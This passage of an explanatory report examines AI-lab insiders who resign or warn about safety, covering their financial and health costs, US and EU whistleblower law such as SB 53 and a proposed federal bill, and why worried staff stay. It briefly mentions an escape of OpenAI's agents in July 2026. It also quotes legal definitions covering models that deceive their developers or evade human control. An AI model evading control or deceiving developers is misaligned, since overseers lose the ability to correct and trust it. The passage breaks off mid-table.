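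The move can also pay well. On the common four-year vesting schedule, someone who joined Anthropic in May 2024 would have vested more than 60 percent of their first grant by the time the company listed in November 2026. Leaving OpenAI in protest may not have cost them any money in the end. Joining Anthropic also gave them a financial stake in the company that gains most from criticism of OpenAI, although people who sincerely think Anthropic is safer have good reason to want to work there.

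This route is open only to people who object to a particular company. Coxon had already moved from OpenAI to Anthropic when he concluded that neither was acting responsibly. He could hardly join a third frontier lab after telling the public that the whole industry was gambling with people's lives. He told Booth that he hoped to follow the example of Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, best known for the forecast *AI 2027*, and help people understand "what the world will look like", though he was not yet sure what form the work would take. Two months after he resigned, he was due to appear at Stanford University with the philosopher Rob Reich, according to an event listing on Stanford HAI's *Regulation, Policy, Governance* page.

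Gebru, Kokotajlo and Brundage founded organisations where criticism was part of the job. Such organisations usually depend on donors. A critic funded by donors can speak more freely than a company employee, but people who fund AI safety often know staff at the companies, so a critic of a company those funders admire could find it harder to raise money.

Any career damage from speaking out should be measured against the careers of people who left quietly. OpenAI had many such people. Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, reported Kokotajlo's estimate that about 30 people there had worked on the long-term safety of human-level AI and that only about 16 remained by August 2024. He thought that people were "sort of individually giving up". If those who left quietly found better jobs than those who spoke out, the difference would give some indication of how much speaking out harmed careers, but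 nobody has published that comparison.

### Savings, skills and who lacks them

Savings matter most in the first months. Kokotajlo estimated that he would have had about $300,000 left if OpenAI had cancelled his equity, enough to support a family spending $8,000 a month for about three years. A contractor with $20,000 in savings who spends $4,000 a month has five months. The contractor probably holds no equity, and the company can often end the arrangement without it counting as a dismissal.

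A person on a work visa may have even less time. In the United States, someone on an H-1B visa, the usual permit for skilled foreign staff, generally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find a new sponsor, change immigration status or leave the country. A public dispute with a former employer can make it harder to find a sponsor. Junior employees have usually saved less than senior ones, and fewer people outside the company know their work.

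Evidence from other industries also suggests that rank matters. *How Costly is Whistleblowing?* examined people who reported fraud under the False Claims Act, an American law that gives successful whistleblowers a share of the money the government recovers. They suffered substantial financial losses, especially the rank-and-file employees. The average reward they could expect was about $140,000. An AI researcher who warns about a danger that breaks no law cannot expect such a reward.

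Friends and colleagues can make up for some of this. Kokotajlo and Ziegler organised the "Right to Warn" letter together, and AIWI reports that the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig represented the group without charge. Researchers led by Kate Kenny and Marianna Fotaki surveyed 92 whistleblowers and held more than 60 interviews with whistleblowers and experts, according to the University of Galway. Kenny and Fotaki's *The costs and labour of whistleblowing* concludes that people depend on institutions to get through the period after a disclosure, or on personal networks where institutions fail them. It describes the aftermath as a kind of work that takes a great deal of time and brings legal and medical bills, often while the person's income is falling.

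Annie, a whistleblower in Scotland and one of the project's case studies, got help from a campaign group called Patients First and found a new job in 2018. Her past did not come up in her interviews. Famous AI critics lack this protection, and any employer who considers Coxon will almost certainly know about his resignation already. The publicity may bring him offers, but it also means he cannot choose when to tell an employer that he resigned.

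### Research on whistleblowers' health and income

The bleakest account of whistleblowers' lives is *Whistleblowers: Broken Lives and Organizational Power* (2001) by C. Fred Alford, a political scientist at the University of Maryland. He attended support groups and talked to many whistleblowers, including "several dozen" he interviewed intensively, according to the abstract of his related article in *Whistle-Blowers*. Most had lost their jobs, and many had also lost their homes, friends or families. Alford thought the worst loss was their trust in other people and in justice. He found that they told their stories over and over, as a sequence of events without an ending, and that most would not blow the whistle again.

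Brian Martin, an Australian scholar who studies the suppression of dissent, reviewed Alford's book and accepted that it captured "an important truth". But he objected that Alford had concentrated on the most moral and justified individuals, leaving out people with dubious claims, people who spoke out to protect themselves, and experienced dissenters who know how organisations react and prepare for it. He also complained that Alford looked only at lone employees facing powerful organisations. An employer can expel one person fairly easily, but a group with allies in unions, the press and politics is harder to get rid of.

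Interviews alone cannot show whether whistleblowers are less healthy than other people, so *Mental Health Problems Among Whistleblowers* (van der Velden, Pecoraro and colleagues, 2018) compared 27 Dutch whistleblowers with several other groups. All 27 had reported misconduct to someone outside their organisation. For each whistleblower, the researchers randomly chose five people with the same sex, age group, education and living arrangements.

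Twelve of the 27 whistleblowers, or 44 percent, had severe mental health problems, compared with 7 percent of the matched group. The rate was 24 percent among cancer patients and 34 percent among people whose disabilities limited their work. Because the sample of whistleblowers is small, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 28 to 63 percent, but even the low end is well above the matched group's rate.

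The study found that 85 percent of the whistleblowers had at least one severe symptom, a figure that *The hidden mental health burden of corruption in healthcare* repeats. Many people in the general population would also meet that standard. The researchers used five scales, covering anxiety, depression, distrust, fear of public places and poor sleep, and counted a score as severe if it fell in the worst fifth for the general population. So 20 percent of ordinary people have a severe score on any one scale, and if the scales were unrelated, about 67 percent would have at least one severe score. The true proportion is lower because anxious people also tend to sleep badly, but it must be above 20 percent. The results for single scales are a better guide because they can be compared directly with that 20 percent: 54 percent of the whistleblowers had severe depression scores and 52 percent had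 severe sleeping problems.

About four in five respondents reported a very negative effect on their work, and a similar share reported one on their income. Among those with a partner, 43 percent reported very negative effects on that relationship. Still, 63 percent had a paid job at the time of the survey, compared with 76 percent of the matched group. Many of them probably ended up in worse or less secure work rather than permanently unemployed.

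Van der Velden and colleagues found most of their subjects through an expert group that whistleblowers turn to for help, and only about half of those invited replied. People who reported something, saw it fixed and moved on had little reason to contact such a group. The same problem affects the finding that people who had spoken out before 2012 were no healthier than those who did so later. Their distress may have lasted for years, or those who recovered may have lost contact with the group.

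Surveys of whole workplaces give milder results. IBAC, the anti-corruption commission of the Australian state of Victoria, published research on 17,778 people in 46 organisations. Among those who had reported wrongdoing, 41 percent said managers or colleagues had treated them badly, although 81 percent had experienced some negative repercussion. *How Costly is Whistleblowing?*, which also used a larger sample than earlier work, found no evidence of meaningful social costs. This finding is hard to reconcile with Alford's account of broken families, unless his support groups mainly attracted the people who had suffered most.

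### How far the findings apply to AI staff

Only one of the 27 Dutch whistleblowers was under 35, while Coxon was 27 when he resigned. A younger person has had less time to save, but has more time to start again and is less likely to have children to support. About 70 percent of the Dutch group had worked in government, health care or elsewhere in the non-profit sector, where a person may have only a few possible employers. Frontier AI researchers, by contrast, have rich companies competing to hire them.

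The disputes differ as well. All 27 had reported misconduct, which an employer can deny for years, and Martin notes that an American case can easily take ten years and cost $100,000. Most of the people in the table of departures gave an opinion on their company's priorities, so they could resign, speak publicly and look for other work without waiting for a formal finding. The Dutch figures are a better guide for an AI employee who reports a concealed security breach and then has to prove it.

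Alford's point about lost trust may apply more widely. His subjects were shaken to discover that people in authority routinely lied. Coxon does not fit this pattern, since he thought Anthropic's safety efforts were earnest, but Kokotajlo comes closer. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a proposed California law on the safety of the most powerful models. Kokotajlo told Goldman that this was "in some sense" a betrayal of the plan people at the company had shared in 2022. They had planned to study the risks, agree voluntary limits and use the results as a template for legislation. He was disappointed but said he wasn't surprised.

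Contractors and junior employees probably resemble the people in the older research more than Kokotajlo or Leike do. They are also the least likely to appear in a table of famous departures, so the good outcomes in that table are weak evidence of what would happen to them.

### Ridicule, friendship and regret

Kokotajlo's early fear of media attention had some basis. When Coxon began giving interviews, Gizmodo called him an "AI doomlord" and said it was "gobsmacked" at the response to old news. PC Gamer made fun of Sharma's plan to study poetry and become invisible. Some of this is ordinary criticism of people who chose to address the public, and giving up a salary doesn't exempt their weak arguments from it. After Gebru left Google, anonymous accounts went beyond criticism and harassed her and people who defended her, The Verge reported in March 2021.

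There is little first-hand evidence that AI critics lose their friends. Kokotajlo still had friends working on safety at OpenAI four months after he resigned. Coxon discussed his decision with many colleagues before he left and found they broadly agreed about the danger. Critics in AI often leave behind people who share their fears, whereas a whistleblower who reports fraud may be accusing a colleague. But people who have fallen out with old friends may not want to tell a reporter, and 62 percent of the Dutch whistleblowers who had colleagues reported very negative effects on those relationships.

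Unlike Coxon, who regretted his past work, Kokotajlo did not regret joining OpenAI. He told Goldman that he had learned useful things there and had "probably made a positive difference". Their jobs may explain the contrast, since Coxon trained models and Kokotajlo mostly forecast where they would lead. Kokotajlo did regret not leaving sooner. He had been considering leaving before OpenAI's board dismissed and then reinstated Altman in November 2023, and said "in retrospect, I should have just done it".

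Most of Alford's whistleblowers, by contrast, regretted speaking out. Kokotajlo gave his interview four months after resigning, and Coxon spoke to Booth within days, but about half of the Dutch whistleblowers had spoken out at least four years before the researchers questioned them. Coxon may feel differently in 2030, especially if his warning has changed little or if he has struggled to find work he believes in.

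### Living with the forecast

Some of the worries these people describe have nothing to do with resigning, and they could have had them while staying silent in their jobs. When Adler announced his departure on X in January 2025, he wrote that when he thought about where to raise a family or how much to save for retirement, he wondered whether humanity would survive long enough for it to matter. Coxon told Booth that it takes time "to fully internalize emotionally" that there is a decent chance of everything going wrong.

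Suppose two researchers at the same company both expect a catastrophe within ten years, and both lie awake over whether to have children. One resigns in public and the other stays. Only the one who resigns loses her pay and reads insults about herself online, so only those harms result from speaking out. The one who stays has a different burden, because she works every day on something she thinks may kill her family. Coxon described colleagues in roughly this position, who had accepted that the race would continue and tried to make their own part of it as safe as they could. Resigning may even have been a relief to some of those who left.

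The belief also makes a financial sacrifice feel smaller, as it did for Kokotajlo. That can make it easier to speak out, but discounting the future is dangerous if the forecast is wrong. A researcher who stops saving $20,000 a year because she expects the world to end will have $200,000 less in savings after ten years, before counting any investment returns. A couple who put off having children for the same reason may later be unable to have them.

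Nobody had measured the whistleblowers' health before they spoke out, so the Dutch study could not show whether their distress began before or after the disclosure. Van der Velden and colleagues thought it very unlikely that more than 80 percent of them had already been suffering. That assumption is reasonable for a civil servant who came across a fraud, but less safe for someone who spent years at work thinking about human extinction. To learn what speaking out does to AI staff, researchers would have to compare those who resigned in public with equally frightened colleagues who stayed, and ideally question both groups before anyone left.

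## What the law protects and where insiders can turn

US law usually protects AI employees from retaliation for raising an alarm only when they report illegal conduct, but much of what frightens AI insiders is legal.

### The gap in American law

Federal law protects whistleblowers in private companies through separate statutes for particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as unsafe workplaces and fraud against shareholders. A warning that a new AI model is dangerous generally falls outside all of them, as Sayidali and colleagues point out. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act gives government employees broader rights, covering them if they disclose a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, even if nobody has broken a law.

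Most states protect only reports of illegal conduct. California's general whistleblower law covers an employee who tells a government agency or a superior about what she reasonably believes is a violation, but it excludes contractors. New York's law also covers reports of danger to the public.

Sayidali and colleagues use the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 as an example. If an employee had seen the risk beforehand and warned a government body, it is unclear whether any law would have protected her, because she would have been predicting a danger rather than reporting a violation.

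The Sarbanes-Oxley Act has protected Anthropic's employees since the company listed on the Nasdaq. An employee who reasonably believes that Anthropic has defrauded shareholders by hiding a safety problem can now report it to a federal regulator. But if the company frankly describes a danger to investors, its employees have no such fraud to report.

### Who may report what under California's SB 53

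California tried to fill part of the gap with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which became law in September 2025. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million count as "large" and have more duties.

In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identified only two publicly known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, and classed only OpenAI as large. More companies have probably crossed the law's computing threshold since then. If a company does not publish how much computing power it uses, its staff may not know whether the law covers them.

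Any employee may report a violation of SB 53 itself, because the state's general whistleblower law applies to it. Such violations include:

- making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the company made it reasonably and in good faith;
- failing to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury;
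- releasing a new frontier model without the required transparency report;
- in the case of a large developer, failing to follow its own published safety framework.

The duty to follow the framework is probably the most useful of these to an ordinary engineer. If a large developer's framework promises a particular test before release and managers skip it, they have broken state law, and an engineer on any team may report them.

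Only a "covered employee" may report a danger that breaks no law. The statute defines this as an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Those incidents include harmful theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and a loss of control that injures or kills someone. They also include cases where a model deceives its developer to get around safety controls and so makes a catastrophe materially more likely, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it.

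A court could read "covered employee" broadly or narrowly. Everyone who works on information security helps prevent the theft of model weights, so a broad reading could include a large share of a lab's staff. On a narrow reading, only the members of a safety team who deal with catastrophic risks would qualify.

A covered employee also needs reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" resulting from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight;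 or evade human control.

The Institute for Law & AI expects these thresholds to deter people from reporting, since nobody can calculate how many deaths an unprecedented technology will cause. The definition also omits some large dangers. An employee who fears that criminals will direct a model to attack hospitals cannot report this as a catastrophic risk, however many patients might die, because a person would be in charge of the attack.

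### Where SB 53 reports go and how the law enforces protection

A covered employee may report a catastrophic risk to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate. "Federal authority" might not include members of Congress. The law does not explicitly protect employees who tell the public, even in an emergency. The statute, as published by FindLaw, bars frontier developers from making contracts that prevent the permitted disclosures, so an agreement like OpenAI's old exit terms could not stop a covered employee from going to the attorney general.

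Large developers must also set up an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must update the employee who made a report each month on what they have done about it, and share reports and responses with officers and directors at least quarterly. If a report accuses an officer or director, the company does not have to share it with that person, according to Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*.

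People who report anonymously may still be identified. If only six people know about a failed test, the company can guess who reported it, and SB 53 does not explicitly forbid it to try to find out. The law also lets a covered employee use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but protects her from retaliation only if she has "reasonable cause", which is harder to establish. Someone with an honest but poorly supported suspicion could therefore use the channel as the law intends, be identified, and have no claim under SB 53 if the company dismisses her.

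An employee who suffers retaliation can sue for damages and ask a court to stop it. Courts judge her claim by the "contributing factor" test, which is easier for her to meet. The state can add a fine of up to $10,000 per violation, but a company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in that much in about ten minutes, so the threat of a lawsuit is a much stronger deterrent.

### The late amendments

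The legislature weakened SB 53 shortly before passing it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September 2025 analysis, *SB 53*, lists the changes. Legislators removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, limited some categories of critical safety incident to cases that cause actual harm, cut the maximum penalty for breaking the law's transparency rules from $10 million to $1 million, and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) criticised the late amendments for narrowing eligibility and weakening safeguards.

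The committee's stated reason was "to address opposition concerns". Several business groups opposed the bill or wanted it amended, while Anthropic supported it. Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, had already seen the governor veto SB 1047, a much broader bill, so he may have preferred a weaker law to the risk of another veto.

There is also a reasonable case for protecting only safety staff when they report dangers that break no law, since they are likely to understand the risks best, as the Institute for Law & AI acknowledges. But that does not justify excluding contractors, whom frontier labs often hire to evaluate models and test them for weaknesses by attacking them. A contractor may know more about a dangerous result than most employees do.

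### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The main federal proposal is the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which the Republican senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties. It would cover current and former employees and contractors, whatever team they work on. They could report:

- a violation of federal law connected with AI;
- a company's failure "to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security;
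- a security lapse that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI.

A complaint like Aschenbrenner's, that OpenAI's security was too weak, would fit the last category even if the company had broken no law. The bill has no threshold of 50 deaths.

The protection would cover reports to regulators, law enforcement agencies, members of Congress and managers, but not to journalists. An employee who suffered retaliation would complain to the Labor Department, and could go to federal court and request a jury if the department had not decided within 180 days. She would need to show only that her report was a contributing factor in the retaliation. If she won, she would get her job back, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs. No contract could waive these rights or force her into arbitration first.

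In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) support the bill but propose amendments to close its gaps. They write for two organisations that campaign on AI risk. Their main objection is to the words "failure to appropriately respond", which have no precedent in federal whistleblower law. An employee would have to show both that a danger existed and that the company responded inadequately. A company that had held a few meetings about the danger could argue that it had responded.

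Staff at outside testing organisations would also lack protection against the lab whose model they examine, because the lab does not employ them. Gitau and colleagues would extend the bill to anyone with access to a non-public system under a written agreement.

They also want "back pay" to explicitly include equity. They cite self-reported figures that put an Anthropic engineer's median annual pay at about $557,000, roughly half of it in equity. If Anthropic dismissed such an engineer and she won her case after two years without other work, double back pay would be about $1.1 million before interest on her cash salary alone, or about $2.2 million if it included equity at the same value.

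Gitau and colleagues propose giving employees on visas temporary permission to stay and work once they show that retaliation has put their immigration status at risk. This would help them more than back pay would, because they may have to leave the country years before a court decides their case.

The act was still a proposal on 20 August 2026, when Sayidali and colleagues urged Congress to strengthen it. In June, Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat, had also offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass.

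### Whistleblower clauses in the other 2026 bills

*The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026)*, dated 2 June, borrows most of Grassley's text, including the remedies and the list of recipients. But it defines an "AI violation" only as a breach of federal law or related rules, and leaves out the category of substantial danger.

The draft might restore that category by also protecting "any other lawful disclosure" under two paragraphs of the statute for government employees, one of which covers substantial and specific dangers. A lawyer could argue that this extends the same right to AI staff, but a company could answer that those paragraphs concern only government employees. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, mentions only reports of federal violations,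 which supports the company's reading.

For three years, the draft would also override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. California's general whistleblower law would survive, but SB 53's transparency rules probably would not. Employees would then have fewer violations to report and might also lose the right to report catastrophic risks.

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, turned the part of this plan that deals with frontier models into the FRONTIER Act. They introduced it on 23 July, and the House sent it to two committees (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Their announcement describes audits and incident reports but does not mention whistleblowers (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The version revised in December would leave stricter state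 laws in place, but the bill had not become law by early that month.

### The European Union

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe, including American ones. The EU's whistleblower directive, which member states implement through their own laws, protects people who report breaches of the Act. It also protects their family members, which California's SB 53 does not. The Institute for Law & AI considers this a serious omission, because spouses in the San Francisco Bay Area often both work in AI.

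Insiders can report breaches to the European AI Office, the EU body that supervises general-purpose models. Gitau and colleagues describe its reporting channel as the world's first to specialise in AI.

The directive also protects some disclosures to the public. Broadly, a person may go to the press if the authorities have failed to act on an earlier report, or if she has reason to believe that a breach poses an imminent danger to the public. The disclosure must still concern a breach of EU law. But the AI Act requires makers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so an engineer who considers a training run reckless might be able to argue that her company has neglected that duty.

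These rules would help an engineer in Paris or Dublin far more than one in San Francisco. The engineer in San Francisco could report to the AI Office, but European law probably could not stop her American employer from firing her.

### One engineer under each law

Suppose a pretraining engineer in San Francisco believes her company's next training run will probably produce a model that escapes human control. The run is legal, and the company has followed its published safety framework. She tells a journalist, and the company fires her. The table compares her legal protection with the protection she would have had if she had gone to a regulator instead, or if she had worked on the safety team.

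| Law or proposal | Tells a journalist | Tells a regulator | Is on the safety team and tells a regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's general law | No protection | No protection, because she reports no violation | No protection |
| SB 53 | No protection | Probably none, unless a court reads "covered employee" broadly | Probably protected, if the danger is catastrophic and she tells the attorney general or a federal authority |
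| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | No protection | Protected if she reasonably believes the company failed to respond appropriately | Same |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | No protection | Probably none | Same |
| EU rules, if she worked in Europe | Probably none, because the run is legal | Protected only if she has reason to believe the run breaches EU law | Same |

An insider who reports to a regulator and then also tells a journalist could weaken her position. The company could say it fired her over the newspaper article, which it may lawfully do. Under a "contributing factor" test, it would still have to prove convincingly that it would have fired her even if she had not reported to the regulator, but the article would make that easier to prove.

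These laws would also do little for someone in Coxon's position, because they forbid employers to punish people, and Coxon resigned. A right to reinstatement or back pay does not normally compensate an employee for equity she gives up by leaving voluntarily.

### Company policies and independent advice

Many employees will first look at their own company's promises, such as the ban on retaliation in OpenAI's published policy. In California, SB 53 applies regardless of company policy. Employers must also tell staff about their rights under the law and get them to acknowledge a written notice every year, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025).

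An employee reading her company's whistleblowing policy should check who receives the reports. The Institute for Law & AI warns that people may hesitate to use a channel run by the company's lawyers, whose duty is to the company, or by an executive a report might accuse. Outsiders cannot check for such conflicts without the policy's full text. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) is campaigning for companies to publish their policies.

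AIWI, an independent non-profit, also helps individual insiders. Its Contact Hub connects them with lawyers and financial support, often for free, and it offers guidance on digital privacy and grants for whistleblowers' legal defence. Through its Third Opinion service, insiders can anonymously ask questions of independent experts they and AIWI choose together.

Third Opinion is for people who are not yet sure that anything is wrong. An engineer might ask, without naming her company or describing its models, whether it is normal to begin a large training run before finishing tests on the previous model. An expert could tell her that the practice is common and fairly safe, or that she should see a lawyer. But even a general question can identify her if it concerns an unusual project, and using the service does not release her from her confidentiality agreement.

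### Rewards, anonymity and a dedicated office

Some reformers want to pay whistleblowers, as the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission does for tips about financial misconduct. Gitau and colleagues suggest that a court could order a company to vest a whistleblower's equity early, which they think would give people a strong incentive to report violations.

Rewards work best when an agency can prove a violation and collect money for it. If California paid informants 30 percent of any fine under SB 53, even the maximum fine of $1 million would bring an informant only $300,000, little more than half a year's pay, including equity, for the median Anthropic engineer. A warning about a danger that broke no law would bring nothing. A large enough reward might also tempt people to exaggerate, or to wait for a small violation to grow into one that brought a larger reward. Paying only after an agency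 had confirmed the report would deter invented claims, but it would not give people a reason to report early.

Larger penalties on companies avoid some of these problems. Gitau and colleagues propose fining companies up to 1 percent of worldwide annual revenue for retaliation. A company with $500 million in revenue could be fined $5 million, 500 times California's maximum. They would also copy a California rule under which courts presume retaliation if an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a protected report, unless the employer can show otherwise. Retaliation is often hard to prove, and this rule would help, though an employee who expected to be fired for poor work could file a report to gain 90 days of protection.

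Anonymous reporting protects people who would otherwise stay silent, but it can make a claim harder to check. A secure system that lets investigators send questions to the source would solve much of that problem. California's attorney general runs a whistleblower hotline and must keep a caller's identity confidential during the initial review. The Institute for Law & AI wants stronger guarantees of anonymity and confidentiality for reports made outside the company.

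Under SB 53, the attorney general can receive a warning about a danger that breaks no law, but has no clear mandate to act on it and may have no staff who can assess it. A dedicated office with technical staff could tell a misunderstood experiment from an alarming one and ask the company for records before anyone went to the press, though it would still need the power to order changes.

Companies have reason to worry about what such an office would hold, since a report about weak security might describe exactly how to steal a model. SB 53 deals with this partly by exempting employees' reports from public records requests and requiring officials to consider trade secrets and security before passing them on. An office could use similar rules. Disclosing problems to a few officials with secure systems is much less risky than publishing them, although a government database of frontier labs' weaknesses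 would attract spies.

Mistaken reports would mostly waste time. Suppose an office received 100 reports a year, 90 of them were mistaken, and each took two specialists a week to check. Checking the mistaken ones would take 180 weeks of work, or about a year's work for four people. That would be worthwhile if even one of the other ten prevented a catastrophe. A mistaken warning in a newspaper is more damaging, because the company may lose customers before anyone can check the claim.

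Gitau and colleagues would still protect public disclosure in some cases: when an earlier report has brought no adequate action within a reasonable time, when the danger is imminent and serious, or when the employee reasonably believes that using official channels would be futile or lead to retaliation or a cover-up. They would exclude classified information. The futility condition could be very broad while no agency has the power to stop a dangerous but lawful training run, since almost any worried employee could reasonably call a report futile. Giving an agency that power would narrow the exception and give employees a better reason to go there first.

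Nobody yet knows how many insiders would use such an office. Starting in January 2027, California's attorney general must give the legislature an annual anonymized report on the warnings received from covered employees under SB 53.

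## Why most worried employees stay and a few speak

Better laws and safer reporting channels would mainly help people who already want to speak. Many of the colleagues Jacob Coxon consulted before he resigned shared his fears but had no plans to leave. He attributed this to fatalism and told Booth there was an "atmosphere of almost resignation."

He found that people debated the risks more openly at Anthropic than at OpenAI. OpenAI leaked more, he said, which made candid discussion difficult and executives' real views harder to discern. He also thought that many more people at OpenAI were there just for the money or had never considered the stakes. This is one man's impression, and he had worked at Anthropic for only four months. But if he is right, some employees at frontier labs stay silent because they are not worried.

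### How the people who stayed replied

Evan Hubinger replied the day after Coxon's post, writing "Jacob is correct here" and putting the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. He added that he believed Anthropic was trying its best, and he kept his job. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the two men as drawing opposite conclusions from the same reasoning. Coxon decided that fear of a faster competitor was not a good enough reason to continue, while Hubinger decided that it was and said so.

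*I Agree With Jacob*, a blog post by paddo (2026), recounts similar responses from others. Anthropic researchers Samuel Marks and Joe Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Two members of OpenAI's safety staff wrote in a personal capacity that the labs should slow down. The companies were more guarded. Anthropic told CBS that it had some of the industry's strongest safeguards, and OpenAI declined to comment to three news outlets.

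Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further than his company's statement. On 13 September he told CNN that he agreed with Coxon far more than he disagreed. His essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", published a day earlier, raised two of Coxon's main concerns, self-improving AI and the escape of OpenAI's agents in July.

Coxon and Amodei disagreed about what to do. Coxon had written that the solution might require a temporary ban on making models more capable, and that no private company should launch the final stage of AI development by itself. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". paddo concluded that the two agreed about the danger but disagreed about who should be in control, and that Amodei's agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing". The two texts support the first conclusion well. The second is harder to judge, because Anthropic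 was about to sell shares to the public and investors could have reacted badly to Amodei's agreement.

### The argument for staying, premise by premise

The usual argument for staying has three premises:

1. The race will continue whether or not one employee leaves.
2. Work on safety needs access to the most capable models, which the frontier labs control.
3. Insiders can influence what their company does.

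If all three are true, a worried employee probably does more good inside the company than outside it.

The first premise is very likely true of any one person. Suppose a researcher who trains models resigns and her replacement is 95 percent as productive. Her departure then removes only 5 percent of her contribution to the race. But the same calculation applies to the good people do by staying. If a safety researcher's replacement would also be 95 percent as productive, staying preserves only 5 percent of the value of her work. To justify staying, she has to believe she is harder to replace than the colleague who trains the models. That may be true, since fewer people specialise in safety.

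A second objection is that the premise holds only for an employee acting alone. Companies depend on scarce staff, so the race would probably slow if everyone who feared a catastrophe left at once. Defenders of staying can reply that no individual controls what the others do. If worried people left one at a time, each company would end up with the staff who worried least.

The second premise is strongest for research on models that a company has not yet released, because outsiders cannot access those models to study them. Critics answer that safety work can also help a company keep going. According to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), researchers often treat alignment as a formal property verifiable with benchmarks and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). Critics call it "safetywashing" when good scores replace a judgement about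 whether the system is acceptable. If an employee's test reassures managers without reducing the danger, it may lead them to release the model sooner.

The reply is that managers might release the model without any test. The dispute then depends on whether a bad test result has ever made the company delay a release or change a model. A safety researcher can often find this out about her own employer, though an outsider usually cannot. This premise does not support someone with Coxon's job, which was to make models more capable.

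Amodei's career counts against the third premise. He left OpenAI with several colleagues over safety and governance, and in an interview quoted by Business Today (2026) he asked "why argue with someone when you don't have the same vision". Daniel Kokotajlo, who had urged Sam Altman to pivot to safety, also left after seeing little change. But these stories are a biased sample, because an employee who persuades her managers to fix a problem has no reason to resign, and the public seldom hears about it.

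Hubinger's reply is better evidence for the premise, since his endorsement attracted attention because he still worked at Anthropic. He and Marks criticised their industry in public without resigning, which shows that the case for staying does not justify silence. An employee who cites her influence as a reason to stay should be able to say how she uses it. Speaking out this way is easier at a company whose chief executive agrees with much of the criticism.

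Some people stay for reasons that have nothing to do with the race. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO talks about being labeled a doomer and his OpenAI departure* reports that Amodei describes his father's death from a disease in 2006 as a driving force behind his stance on AI. Anyone who expects AI to speed up medicine has to weigh the benefits of a pause against the people who would die during it. A few insiders may not regard the end of humanity as the worst outcome. Qureshi describes the journalist Jasmine Sun's off-the-record interviews with AI researchers, one of whom thought superintelligent AIs would deserve a future more than people do, though Sun did not think this belief was common in the labs.

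### Pay, friendship and shared responsibility

An employee who sincerely believes the argument for staying may also have reasons she is slower to mention, most obviously money. In September 2026, an Anthropic researcher with valuable equity had a strong financial reason to wait for the stock market listing in November before saying anything that might end her career there.

Friendship is another reason to stay. Dungan, Waytz and Young (2015) review research on whistleblowing and cite several studies in which people who had taken part in questionable behaviour disparaged those who spoke out against it. A colleague who resigns on moral grounds implies that those who remain are doing something wrong, even if she never says so. In the AI safety movement, where colleagues may also be housemates, she could lose most of her social life. Several former colleagues did publicly endorse Coxon, but his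 case is unusually prominent.

Responsibility also weakens as more people share it. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann described a simple version in 1985 and called it the volunteer's dilemma. Everyone in a group benefits if at least one person acts, but whoever acts suffers some harm. Suppose the harm from speaking out is a tenth as large as each employee's benefit from a public warning. In the equilibrium where everyone behaves alike, each employee is just likely enough to speak that there is a 10 percent chance all the others stay silent.

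In the model, two employees each speak with a probability of 90 percent, which leaves a 1 percent chance that neither does. With 100 employees, each speaks with a probability of about 2.3 percent, and the chance that nobody does rises to about 10 percent. Almost everyone in the larger group stays silent, although they all think a warning is worth what the speaker would lose. The model assumes that one warning is enough, which was doubtful in September 2026, because endorsements from Coxon's colleagues made his post much harder to dismiss.

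Self-deception is the hardest explanation to test. A person who would lose a fortune by leaving has a motive to find the argument for staying convincing, and may not notice that motive. Critics who have already resigned have a similar motive to believe that the danger justified resigning.

### Experiments on fairness and loyalty

Psychologists have tested the effect of loyalty more directly. In *The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff*, Waytz, Dungan and Young (2013) proposed that people who consider reporting someone weigh fairness, or treating everyone by the same rules, against loyalty to their own group. They ran five studies with participants from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks.

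| Study | Participants | What the participants did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
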